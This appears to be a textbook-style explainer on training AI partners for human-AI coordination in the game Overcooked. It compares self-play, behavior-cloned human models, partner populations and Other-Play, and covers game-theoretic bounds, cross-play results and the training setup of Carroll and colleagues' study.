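# Behavior-cloned human models for training AI partners in human-AI coordination

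## Overcooked and the training methods compared

Human-AI coordination is the study of how an AI agent can work well with a person on a shared task, often a person it has never met. Much of the research uses a simplified version of the cooking video game *Overcooked*. In one of its kitchens, Coordination Ring, two cooks walk round a central counter between the onions in one corner and the pots in the opposite one. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) watched agents that had practised only with other agents work with people in this kitchen. On any given stretch of the work, such an agent usually went round in one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, while the people had no such habit. When a person came the other way, the two collided repeatedly until the person gave way.

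Walking clockwise and walking anticlockwise are both *conventions*. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both players follow it. The agent had settled on its direction during training, with partners that followed the same convention.

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In a two-player game, the agent also needs a partner during training. The easiest option is a copy of the agent itself. Another is to record people playing, fit a model that imitates them, and train the agent with that model. A third is to train the agent with many different artificial partners, using no human data.

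### The game and its five kitchens

The kitchen is a grid of squares. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, scoop it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At every step a player chooses one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact", whose effect depends on the square in front of the player. A player who interacts with an onion dispenser picks up an onion, and one who interacts with a pot drops the onion in.

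A player or a counter space can hold only one item at a time. One soup therefore takes at least nine interactions (three to fetch onions, three to put them in the pot, and one each to take a dish, fill it and deliver it), plus walking. The players can divide this work badly in many ways. Both see the whole kitchen, so their coordination failures never come from one player lacking information about the pots.

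The game's details vary a little between studies. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses tomatoes instead of onions and runs each game for 540 steps, compared with 400 in Carroll and colleagues. The public software package, HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI*, now allows soups of up to three ingredients. In any version, a score of 200 points means ten soups.

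Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, known as *layouts*, and researchers still use all five in 2026. One of them, Cramped Room, is a single small room with one pot. Either cook could make soup alone, but the difficulty is that the two are likely to block each other while the pot stands idle.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the cooks work in separate rooms and share two pots that sit between them. On the left, the serving counter is close and the ingredients are far away, and the reverse is true on the right. Each cook can do the entire job, but the pair scores more if the right-hand cook fills the pots and the left-hand cook delivers.

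*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes Coordination Ring as having ingredients, dishes and the serving counter at the bottom left and both pots at the top right. *MARS-RA* (2026) identifies those two corners as the choke points. Two cooks circling in the same direction never meet head-on, and the direction they choose doesn't affect the score.

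In Forced Coordination, the cooks can't collide, but neither can make a soup alone. The left-hand cook has the onions and dishes and must pass them across a shared counter to the right-hand cook, who has the pots and the serving counter. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that this makes the layout sensitive to handoff conventions. An onion left on the wrong part of the shared counter may stay there.

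Counter Circuit is a larger ring around a long table, with the pots, onions, dishes and serving counter on four different sides. Cooks can carry everything around the ring, but then they must agree on a direction, as in Coordination Ring. Passing onions straight across the table is better, but only if the cook on the far side picks them up.

### A fixed partner as part of the kitchen

Researchers usually model Overcooked as a two-player cooperative Markov game. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) defines this game by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a horizon H, which is the length of the game. A state specifies where both cooks stand, what they hold and what is in each pot. If the cooks take actions a and b in state s, the next state is T(s, a, b) and both receive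 the reward R(s, a, b), which is 20 when somebody delivers a soup.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The expected return of a pair of policies is the total score they can expect together:

J(π₁, π₂) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ]

where the sum runs over the steps of the game, π₁ chooses the actions aₜ and π₂ the actions bₜ. There is only one J, shared by both players, and this is what makes the game cooperative.

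Now hold π₂ fixed. The second cook's behavior is then just one more regularity of the kitchen, and it can disappear into the rules:

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) · [T(s, a, b) = s′]

R′(s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) · R(s, a, b)

The square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if not. The result is a Markov decision process, the ordinary single-agent problem in which one agent acts, the state changes with known or unknown probabilities, and the agent receives a reward. Suppose the partner, standing in a certain corner of Coordination Ring, steps clockwise four times out of five. If the agent tries to squeeze past in the opposite direction, it fails with probability 0.8, as if the floor there were slippery. Any single-agent learning algorithm can handle this kind of randomness. Carroll and colleagues embedded a model of a human player in the game's dynamics in this way and trained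 an agent on the result.

According to Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the reduction to a single-agent problem is exact when the other players' policies are fixed, but does not hold when they are learning at the same time, because P′ and R′ then change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they modeled the human player as stationary, although real players adapt during a game. The single-agent problem therefore describes play with the model exactly but play with a person only approximately.

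The choice of partner built into the environment's rules also matters a good deal. *Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2023) gives a small two-agent example in which changing the partner's fixed policy changes the first agent's best action in the same state. Similarly, in Coordination Ring, if the partner moves clockwise, the agent's best choice is to move clockwise too.

### Four kinds of training partner

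A *best response* to a partner π₂ is the policy π that scores highest with that partner, meaning it maximizes J(π, π₂). If the partner in Forced Coordination always leaves onions on the top counter, the best response is to collect them there.

*Self-play* has no given π₂. The agent practises with copies of itself, and the algorithm searches for the pair of policies with the highest J. In Coordination Ring, both copies can go clockwise or both can go anticlockwise, and chance decides which solution a training run reaches. Jha and colleagues point out that neither copy then has any incentive to explore the other direction, since changing direction alone only produces collisions. Training a small group of agents on one another does not necessarily help. Carroll and colleagues tried this with population-based training, and its agents were as headstrong in the ring as the self-play ones.

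Human data enters through *behavior cloning*, which is supervised learning: given a recorded state, predict the action the person took. With N recorded pairs of state sᵢ and action aᵢ, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the cross-entropy loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The loss is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the person's actual move, averaged over all moves. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. A model that guesses evenly among the six actions has a loss of 1.79 on every move. If people leaving the bottom-left corner of Coordination Ring with an onion went clockwise in 60 percent of the recorded cases, a well-fitted model does so about 60 percent of the time.

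This formula does not include points for soup. The resulting *cloned human model* is good to the extent that it resembles the recorded players, including their delays and mistakes. The data don't constrain what the model does in states that no recorded player reached. This is one case of *distribution shift*, which means meeting states or partner behavior at test time that were absent from training. An agent that has only circled clockwise has the same problem when another player walks towards it.

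To turn the model into a training partner, researchers freeze it, treat it as part of the kitchen as above, and train a best response to it by reinforcement learning. Papers call the resulting agent PPO_BC (after the learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization) or BCP (behavioral cloning play). The plain name is a *clone-trained agent*. In the ring, it practises with a partner that sometimes goes around in the opposite direction, as people do.

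A *partner population* replaces the single frozen partner with a set P of them, and the agent learns whatever scores best on average:

maximize E[ J(π, πᵢ) ], with πᵢ drawn from P

If half the partners in the set go clockwise and half anticlockwise, no fixed direction does well, so the agent has to look which way its partner is heading. Strouse and colleagues freeze the partners so that the agent must adapt to them and cannot wait for them to adapt to it. Jha and colleagues also call this arrangement "population-based training", but in the method of that name that Carroll and colleagues tried, the agents in the group all keep learning. In this formulation, clone training is the case where P has a single member, which is learned from human records.

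### Playing with strangers

Self-play scores don't measure how well an agent plays with partners it hasn't trained with. *Cross-play* tests this by pairing agents from independent training runs, such as two Overcooked agents that learned Coordination Ring from different random starting points. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) describe the standard calculation in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* Researchers train n agent pairs separately and fill an n × n table, where the entry in row i and column j is the return when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. The average of the diagonal is the self-play score, and the average of the other entries is the cross-play score. A large difference between the two means that the agents depend on habits they share only with their own training partners.

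Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, did this with ten self-play agents in each of the original layouts:

| Layout | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 |

Two of the kitchens show practically no gap. Coordination Ring shows the widest, although *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility* counts it among the layouts where players can score well with different partners. The cross-play scores there had a mean of 96 and a standard deviation of 72, which suggests that some pairs coordinated well and others hardly at all. Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the gap to unfamiliar states rather than clashing conventions, and doubt that Overcooked is a suitable benchmark for coordination with strangers.

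One concern about cross-play is that runs of the same program may be more alike than agents from separate laboratories. Wolski and colleagues tested this by varying code details across 11 implementations of one training method. Agents from the same implementation scored an average of 4.89 together, and agents from different implementations scored 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference. However, they tested only one method in one game, which was not Overcooked. A good cross-play score also does not show that an agent will work well with people. A poor score is more informative, because agents that cannot work with other runs of their own training method are unlikely to work with a human.

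The goal behind these tests is *zero-shot coordination*, which means playing well with a new partner without practicing together. In Overcooked, the score counts from the first step of the first game with that partner. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a narrower meaning, in which the players' designers agree beforehand on a learning method but on nothing else. In their example, two players each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, they get 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two strangers trained this way match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. If both instead reason that the 0.9 lever is the only one they can single out, they get 0.9.

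The narrow meaning of zero-shot coordination matters because human players have not agreed to use any learning method. An agent that pulls the one lever that differs from the rest does well only if its partner has reasoned the same way. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, observe that a best response to ordinary self-play agents would instead choose among the other nine. Jha and colleagues reserve "ad hoc teamwork" for play with partners from a different training method. Strouse and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms, and studies with live players generally use the wide sense.

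Hu and colleagues note that if we could accurately predict what people will do in any situation, zero-shot coordination with them would reduce to learning a best response to the prediction. Behavior cloning is appealing because it offers a rough version of that prediction, but it requires collecting human games. Experiments therefore need to test whether imitated human play, with all its gaps, makes a better training partner than copies of the agent, and whether a sufficiently varied set of artificial partners makes the human data unnecessary.

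## Why an agent that expects an optimal partner does badly with people

Programs trained by self-play have beaten the best human players at Go and poker without practicing against people. The programs won despite a distribution shift: human opponents play very differently from the copies used in training. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why the same shift does much more damage when the human is a teammate.

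### Two game trees

In both trees the AI moves left or right, then the human moves left or right, and the game ends. A single table of payoffs to the AI reproduces both cases:

| | Human goes left | Human goes right |
|---|---|---|
| AI goes left | 1 | 8 |
| AI goes right | 3 | 7 |

In the competitive game, whatever the AI gains the human loses, so a competent human picks the lower number in the row. The AI calculates that going left would end in 1 and going right in 3, so it goes right. If the human then mistakenly goes right too, the AI's payoff rises from 3 to 7.

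In the cooperative game, both players receive the number in the table. An AI that expects a perfect partner goes left to get the 8. If the human mistakenly goes left too, both players get 1 instead, the lowest payoff in the game.

Suppose the human makes the mistake with probability q. In the cooperative game, going left is worth 8 − 7q on average and going right is worth 7 − 4q. The two are equal at q = 1/3, so if q is higher, the AI should go right and give up the chance of an 8. Its best move therefore depends on how often its partner errs, which it can't learn by practicing with a copy of itself that never errs. In the competitive game, going right is worth 3 + 4q on average. An AI that knew q was above 2/3 could earn more by going left, but going right guarantees at least 3 whatever q is.

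The argument generalizes. In a zero-sum game, where the two players' payoffs add up to zero, let J(π, σ) be the score of agent π against opponent σ. Every π has a worst opponent. A minimax policy π* is one whose score against its worst opponent is as high as possible, and we can call that score v. Any other opponent is at least as good for the agent, so

J(π*, σ) ≥ v for every σ.

This guarantee holds against an opponent of any skill, human or not. If self-play converges in such a game, it finds a policy with this guarantee. Treutlein and colleagues note that all optimal policies in these games are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which one a training run reaches. Real programs only approximate π*, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

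In a cooperative game, self-play looks for the pair (π*, σ*) with the highest joint score. The inequality that follows from this runs the other way:

J(π*, σ) ≤ J(π*, σ*) for every σ.

An agent's score with its own copy is thus the most it can get with any partner, and self-play guarantees no minimum. One could train for the worst case here too, which in the table means going right for a guaranteed 3. But in Forced Coordination the guaranteed score is zero for every agent, because a left-hand cook who never passes an onion stops all the soup. Worst-case training also assumes a partner who wants the team to fail, which is an odd assumption about a teammate.

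Carroll and colleagues give a kitchen version of the cooperative tree in the Asymmetric Advantages layout. One pot holds a finished soup and the other still needs an onion. The human is close to the dishes and the soup. Given the layout, the best plan is for the human to add the missing onion and the agent to deliver the soup, but the human is about to pick up a dish. An agent that expects an optimal partner assumes the human will turn round for the onion, so it keeps walking towards its own dishes. Both cooks are then going for the same soup, and nobody is filling the other pot.

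Teams of people and AI agents did well in the video games *Dota* and *Capture the Flag*, even though the agents had trained mainly against one another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the agents' individual skill may explain these results better than any coordination with the humans.

### A corridor with two directions

A partner can depart from the agent's plan without making a mistake. Coordination Ring can be simplified to a corridor game with ten laps, where each player chooses to go clockwise or anticlockwise on each lap. If they choose the same direction, they deliver a soup and score 20 points. Otherwise they collide and score nothing. Two copies of an agent trained together settle on one direction and score the full 200 points.

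Now pair a clockwise agent with people, a share p of whom go clockwise on every lap while the rest always go the other way. The agent averages 200p points:

| Share of people going clockwise | Agent fixed on clockwise | Agent that watches one lap, then follows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 180 |
| 60% | 120 | 180 |
| 90% | 180 | 180 |
| 100% | 200 | 180 |

The people who walk anticlockwise are following the other convention, not playing badly. The watching agent stands aside on the first lap, sees which way the person goes and goes the same way for the other nine. It does better than the fixed agent unless more than nine people in ten walk the same way as the fixed agent.

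Self-play does not favor the watching agent, because the fixed agent scores 200 with a copy of itself and any lap spent watching lowers that score. Two watching agents paired together would do even worse, since each would stand aside for the other.

Jha and colleagues studied a similar problem in the Dual Destination game. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid. They earn 3 points for each step they occupy two different green squares and lose 1 point every step. Self-play can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down" or on the reverse, and agents from separate self-play runs failed to coordinate even on the grid they had trained on. An agent trained with a varied partner population did better there, but failed when the researchers moved the squares. The best results came from agents that trained only with copies of themselves, on grids whose starting positions and goals changed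 every game. They reached 0.931 of the maximum score, against 0.955 for an ideal partner that responds perfectly to either convention. Variety in the task can partly substitute for variety in partners, at least in a game this small.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues proposed removing arbitrary choices like the direction of travel from self-play itself, without any human data. Their method, Other-Play, relies on the symmetries of a game. A symmetry φ is a relabeling of states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged:

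P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a), and likewise for rewards and observations.

In the corridor game, swapping "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" everywhere is a symmetry. Other-Play trains an agent with a copy of itself after applying a random symmetry to the copy:

maximize E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ], with φ drawn uniformly from the set of symmetries.

Each player receives its own random relabeling at the start of every training game, and the learning algorithm stays the same. A habit that depends on the labels then fails as often in training as it would with a stranger. In the ten-lever game, agents trained this way choose the 0.9 lever.

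"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination tests its method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and exchange limited hints. The maximum score is 25. The five card colors are interchangeable, so the method uses color swaps as its symmetries. Agents trained with the baseline method scored 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with independently trained partners. With Other-Play, the score with training partners barely changed, at 23.93, and the score with independently trained partners rose to 15.32. Adding a training task in which the agent predicts which cards are playable raised that score to 22.07.

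In a test with 20 board game club members, people averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The researchers call these results preliminary, but the gap is large for so few games.

One remaining problem with Other-Play is that several incompatible policies can all be optimal under its objective. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game in which each player pulls one of two levers, and the pair gains 1 point for matching or loses 1 for not matching. In the first round the players can only guess. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Each rule averages 0.5 points when both players follow it. A player who repeats and a player who switches average −0.5 together, because every match in the first round leads to a miss in the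 second. Most people would probably repeat, but the Other-Play objective doesn't favor repeating.

Other-Play also needs a list of symmetries in advance, and Gessler and colleagues point out that in Overcooked these depend on the layout. Many kitchen habits don't correspond to any symmetry. If one pot is slightly closer than the other, "fill the near pot first" and "fill the far pot first" are different strategies with different scores, and no relabeling turns one into the other. Private conventions can also survive if they treat all labels alike. For example, one Other-Play agent in Hanabi used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card".

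Gessler and colleagues tested Other-Play in six new kitchens where cooks had to share information about recipes. The agents scored between 121 and 175 with their training partners and between −11 and 62 with independently trained ones.

Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude whatever players might share from outside the game, such as the meaning of a label or the general knowledge that lets two friends who lose each other in New York guess the same meeting place. This is the most important omission for work with people, because people rely on such knowledge all the time. If 90 percent of people kept to one side of a corridor out of habit, an Other-Play agent would have no way of knowing it, because an agent needs data about people to learn such a habit.

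### What a wrong human model can cost

An agent can train with a model of people instead of a copy of itself, but the model will have some error. The worst-case loss in performance from this error can be calculated exactly.

Let h be a person's policy and m the model's. In a given state, their total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If the person goes left 60 percent of the time and right 40 percent, and the model 59 and 41 percent, the distance is 0.01. If we correlate their random choices so that they agree as often as possible, the probability that they choose differently equals this distance. Suppose the distance is at most e in every state, a game lasts H steps, and each step earns between 0 and R points.

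Run two games side by side with the same agent, one with the person and one with the model, and line up the random choices. As long as the games are identical, the partners choose differently at any step with probability at most e. The chance that the games have come apart by step t is therefore at most te. Until they do, they earn the same points, and afterwards they can differ by at most R per step. Adding up te·R over all H steps gives the largest possible gap D between the agent's expected scores in the two games:

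D = eRH(H + 1)/2

Now let πₘ be the best response to the model and πₕ the best response to the person. The cost of having trained with the wrong partner is

J(πₕ, h) − J(πₘ, h) = [J(πₕ, h) − J(πₕ, m)] + [J(πₕ, m) − J(πₘ, m)] + [J(πₘ, m) − J(πₘ, h)]

The middle bracket is zero or negative because πₘ is the best policy with the model. Each of the other two brackets is the difference between one agent's scores in the two games, so neither exceeds D. The total loss is therefore at most 2D = eH(H + 1)R, which is at most 2eH²R.

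Both H and R are large in Overcooked. With a model that is wrong one percent of the time (e = 0.01), H = 400 steps and R = 20 points per soup, 2eH²R comes to 64,000 points, while actual scores are in the hundreds. The sharper expression eH(H + 1)R gives 32,080, which is no more useful, because even a pair that delivered a soup at every step would score only 8,000.

A tighter bound does not help much. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that te overstates the chance that the games have diverged, since it eventually exceeds 1. The exact worst case is 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ. This correction lowers the worst-case loss to about 12,100 points, still above the 8,000. The loss is guaranteed to be at most one soup only if the model differs from the person in no more than about one move in 160,000.

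Lobel and Parr prove that the general bound on the gap D cannot be improved, by constructing a case that reaches it. In that case, one state gives a reward at every step forever, another never gives any, and a small modeling error lets the process slip from the first state into the second. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how the model learns, not from sharper analysis.

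*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) shows a related result for an agent trained with a population of partners. The agent's score with a person stays close to its training score if the person's policy is close to that of some partner in the population. Two policies are close if, for every action in every state, the ratio of the two probabilities differs from 1 by less than ε. Each step can then shrink the probability of a successful game by a factor of 1 − ε. Over 400 steps with ε = 0.01, the guaranteed score is 1.8 percent of the training score, or less than 4 points out of 200.

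These results are so weak because they allow for a single unexpected move ruining the rest of the game. In a kitchen, a partner who hesitates for one step usually delays the pair by about one step. If no single move by the partner can change the remaining score by more than u points, the same reasoning gives a loss of at most 2eHu. For u = 2, that is 16 points, less than the value of one soup. For u = 20, it is 160 points, as much as many pairs score in a whole game.

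The value of u depends partly on the agent. When Gessler and colleagues played with publicly available Overcooked agents, one of them clone-trained, and put plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. With such an agent, one odd move by its partner can ruin the whole game.

A one percent error in every state is also an optimistic assumption. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by Carroll and colleagues' cloned human models with games played by people and found that the models covered only a narrow part of what people did.

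### Small errors that compound

A clone's accuracy on recorded games is a poor guide to its error elsewhere. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the clone's moves determine which states it meets next, so one error can lead to more. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem that if a clone errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and can lose at most 1 point per step, it can lose up to T²ε more points than the expert over T steps.

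With ε = 0.01 and T = 400 again, the clone makes its first mistake after 100 steps on average, and it gets through a game without a mistake less than 2 percent of the time. The first mistake may put it somewhere no recorded player stood, where another mistake is more likely. Some of Carroll and colleagues' clones got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into the other player, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place.

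The growth with T² is a worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid it, even one that can ask the expert what to do as it goes along. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the error of cloning with the cross-entropy loss grows only in proportion to T under the common assumption that the same policy applies at every step and the expert always acts the same way in the same state.

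Human players do not always act the same way in the same state. For experts who vary their moves, Foster and colleagues prove that growth with T² is unavoidable in the worst case, although it becomes linear when mistakes are easy to recover from. Their analysis also mostly assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly, which a small network trained on a few games may not be able to do.

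One remedy is to collect data where the clone goes wrong. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in each state the learner reaches, and retrains on all the data collected so far. Carroll and colleagues suggest a version for human models, in which people periodically play with the current agent and the researchers retrain the clone on the new games. This costs more than cloning once because the researchers must keep recruiting players.

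Reinforcement learning makes the clone's errors matter more because the agent learns to seek out situations where the clone's behavior earns it the most points. Suppose policy A scores 200 with both the clone and people. Policy B blocks a doorway that no recorded player ever blocked, and the clone, having no data about this, happens to back away every time. Training selects B because it scores 210 with the clone, even though it scores 120 with people, who expect to get through.

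In the derivation above, this is the last bracket, J(πₘ, m) − J(πₘ, h), the amount by which the model overstates the trained agent's score. The model could overstate or understate the score of an arbitrary policy. But πₘ was selected for its high score with the model, and this selection favors policies whose scores the model overstates. Carroll and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to exploit the clone in this way. They saw a related failure in a planning agent, which got stuck in loops when it relied on one clone's predictions but played with another clone.

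### What the theory leaves open

The game trees and the corridor game suggest two testable predictions. Self-play agents should lose the most with human partners in kitchens that have several equally good routines. A clone-trained agent should do better than a self-play agent if the clone resembles people more closely than the self-play agent's own copy does. The theory doesn't predict how large this gain will be, because its bounds exceed any possible score, or whether the agent will cancel the gain by exploiting the clone. It also doesn't establish whether any gain comes from the clone's resemblance to people or from the wider range of states that a less predictable partner produces.

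A more basic objection to the whole analysis is that people adapt to the agent. Carroll and colleagues saw this in Cramped Room, where their self-play agents kept to one route for delivering soup even if a person stood in the way. People worked out the route and kept clear of it. A clone trained on the current state alone can't learn an agent's habits, so an agent trained with the clone gets no practice with a partner who does.

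The framework can include a person who adapts during a game, because that person follows a fixed rule if the state includes everything that has happened so far. But the clone does not get that history as input, so e may be large no matter how many games the researchers record. People who learn from one game to the next are even harder to include.

Adaptation can also reverse the ranking of the agents. In the corridor example, with half the people going each way, if a person who collides with the agent gives way after k laps and follows it from then on, the agent fixed on clockwise loses 20k points with half its partners and averages 200 − 10k. If people give way after one lap, it scores 190 and beats the watching agent's 180. If they take two laps, the agents tie, and if they take three, the fixed agent scores 170. The fixed agent can thus look like the better partner only because people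 have done all the adjusting. Measuring how quickly real players give way, and how much this narrows the gap between self-play and clone-trained agents, requires games with live players.

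## Simulated tests of agents trained against imitated human players

Games with live players are slow and expensive, so comparing many agents over hundreds of games requires a cheaper partner. Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing Overcooked with each other and randomly split the games in half. They trained a cloned human model on each half. One served as the agents' training partner, and the other, the *human proxy*, was used only to test them. Because agents never train with the proxy, they can't score well just by exploiting the quirks of their training partner.

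### The recorded games

The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and played in pairs through a web version of the game. Each game ran for about 1,200 steps, three times as long as the later test games. The researchers discarded games that ended early, along with games that scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone:

| Layout | Games kept | Lowest score allowed |
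|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 16 | 220 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 17 | 280 |
| Coordination Ring | 16 | 150 |
| Forced Coordination | 12 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 15 | 180 |

The cutoff for Forced Coordination doesn't fit the stated rule, since one cook there can't earn anything alone. The filter also left the clones with few examples of a partner who wanders off or hardly plays. A reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper asked whether the players had gone through the kitchens in a fixed order. They had, so the games in the later kitchens come from more practiced players.

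Each two-player game yields two single-player records, which gives about 36,000 steps per layout, or 18,000 in each half. The researchers trained each clone on 85 percent of one half, roughly 15,300 recorded decisions, and kept the rest for validation.

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that 58 percent of the actions in the human data are "do nothing", presumably because the game's clock keeps running while a player thinks. If that share holds in every kitchen, only about 6,400 of the 15,300 examples contain a step or an interaction.

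This makes a clone's accuracy hard to judge. A model that always predicted "do nothing" would be right 58 percent of the time. A model that gave 58 percent to "do nothing" and 8.4 percent to each of the other actions, regardless of the state of the kitchen, would have a loss of about 1.36, well below the 1.79 from giving every action equal probability. The clones in the 2024 study stayed in one spot most of the time. This partly matches human play, since people pause often, but people choose when to pause.

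### The clone

The clone's input is a list of 64 hand-designed numbers. Some give the distance and direction from the player to the other cook, the closest onion, dish, soup and dispenser, the serving counter, and a pot in each possible condition (empty, one onion, two onions, cooking, ready). The rest describe the player's position, the direction it faces and whether there are empty counters next to it. This summary helps a clone generalize from so little data, because "the closest onion is two squares to the left" can mean the same thing in many parts of the kitchen.

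The network has two hidden layers of 64 units each and about 8,700 weights in total, roughly one for every two training examples. Agents trained by reinforcement learning receive a fuller input of 20 grids, each the size of the kitchen, which together record everything in the state.

In early experiments, behavior-cloned models did better than models trained with generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a policy learns to produce games that a second network can't distinguish from human ones.

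The 64 numbers don't describe the past, and all the players in a half share one clone. In the corridor game from the previous section, suppose half the people always go clockwise and the rest always go counterclockwise. A clone that sees neither who is playing nor what happened on earlier laps picks a direction independently on each lap. With real people, the agent that watches one lap and then follows scores 180, and the fixed agent averages 100. With the clone, the watching agent averages only 90, because the first lap doesn't help it predict the others, while the fixed agent still averages 100. Training with such a clone would therefore favor the wrong agent. The real clone does a little better because its input includes the direction the player is facing, which often reveals which way it has been walking.

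To free stuck clones, a rule makes any clone act at random after three steps in one place, even if it is sensibly waiting beside a pot. Carroll and colleagues saw no unintended effects on the clones, but the rule adds randomness that human play doesn't have.

For each kitchen, they trained five clones and five proxies from different random starting points, then picked one of each by hand. They chose a proxy that scored slightly higher than the clone because they expected any model of a person to play a little worse than the person. The error bars therefore measure how much the trained agents vary between runs, not how much the results would change with a different clone or proxy.

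### Training the agent

The researchers treated the clone as part of the kitchen environment and sampled each of its moves from its predicted probabilities. The agent then learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

PPO plays a batch of games with the current policy. For each action taken, it estimates an advantage A, which measures how much better things went than the agent expected. Let r be the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's probability. PPO then adjusts the policy to increase the average of

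min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" keeps r within the stated limits. Carroll and colleagues set ε to 0.05. If an action went well, making it more likely raises the objective until its probability has grown by 5 percent, and beyond that there is no further gain. The limit keeps one lucky batch from changing the policy too much. Each batch contained 12,000 steps, equal to 30 full games.

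Because an untrained agent acting at random almost never delivers a soup, the researchers gave the agent small extra rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup cooks, and filling the dish. They gradually reduced these rewards to zero, so by the end only deliveries earned a reward.

In most kitchens, an agent trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to cook and let the clone earn the points alone. Judging by the cutoff in the table, one person alone in Cramped Room can earn about 220 points in 1,200 steps, or about 73 in a 400-step game. Because the reward is shared, an agent that stands in a corner beside a clone of that ability also gets about 73 points. A beginner that tries to help mostly gets in the way and lowers the score, so early training encourages it to stay out of the way.

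The solution was to begin with self-play. Two copies of a beginner earn no delivery points until one of them learns to cook, so there is nobody to hide behind. After a while, the researchers gradually replaced the copy with the clone:

| Layout | Self-play only, until step | Clone only, from step |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 500,000 | 3 million |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 1 million | 7 million |
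| Coordination Ring | 2 million | 6 million |
| Forced Coordination | no self-play | the start |
| Counter Circuit | 1 million | 4 million |

In Cramped Room, the agent played equally often with a copy of itself and with the clone at step 1.75 million. Forced Coordination needed no self-play because an idle agent earns no reward there.

Even with the schedule, the trained agent still left most of the hard work to the clone in one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages.

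### Scores with the human proxy

Five kinds of agent each played 400-step games with the proxy. They included the self-play agent, the clone-trained agent, and the clone itself, used directly as the AI player. A fourth came from population-based training with a group of three agents. In each round, every possible pair practised together, and then a copy of the best agent, with slightly changed learning settings, replaced the worst. The group offered little variety because it was small, all its members had the same network design, and the copying made them more alike.

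The fifth agent trained in the same way as the clone-trained agent, but with the proxy as its partner. Carroll and colleagues call its score the "gold standard" because no other agent had access to the exact partner used in the test. In the previous section's notation, with h as the proxy and m as the clone, this agent approximates the best response πₕ and the clone-trained agent approximates πₘ. The difference between their scores estimates J(πₕ, h) − J(πₘ, h), the score lost by training with the wrong model. The estimate is imperfect because PPO doesn't always find the best response.

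Averaged over 100 games and five training runs, the usual order from highest to lowest was:

1. the self-play agent with its own copy
2. the gold standard with the proxy
3. the clone-trained agent with the proxy
4. the clone with the proxy
5. the self-play and population-based agents with the proxy

The drop from the first line to the last is the failure that the game trees predict. Part of it is unavoidable. The proxy is slower and makes more mistakes than a self-play agent, so even the gold standard scores less with the proxy than two self-play agents score together. But the self-play agents also often scored lower with the proxy than the clone did, even though the clone was an imperfect imitation of an average player and had never trained to earn points.

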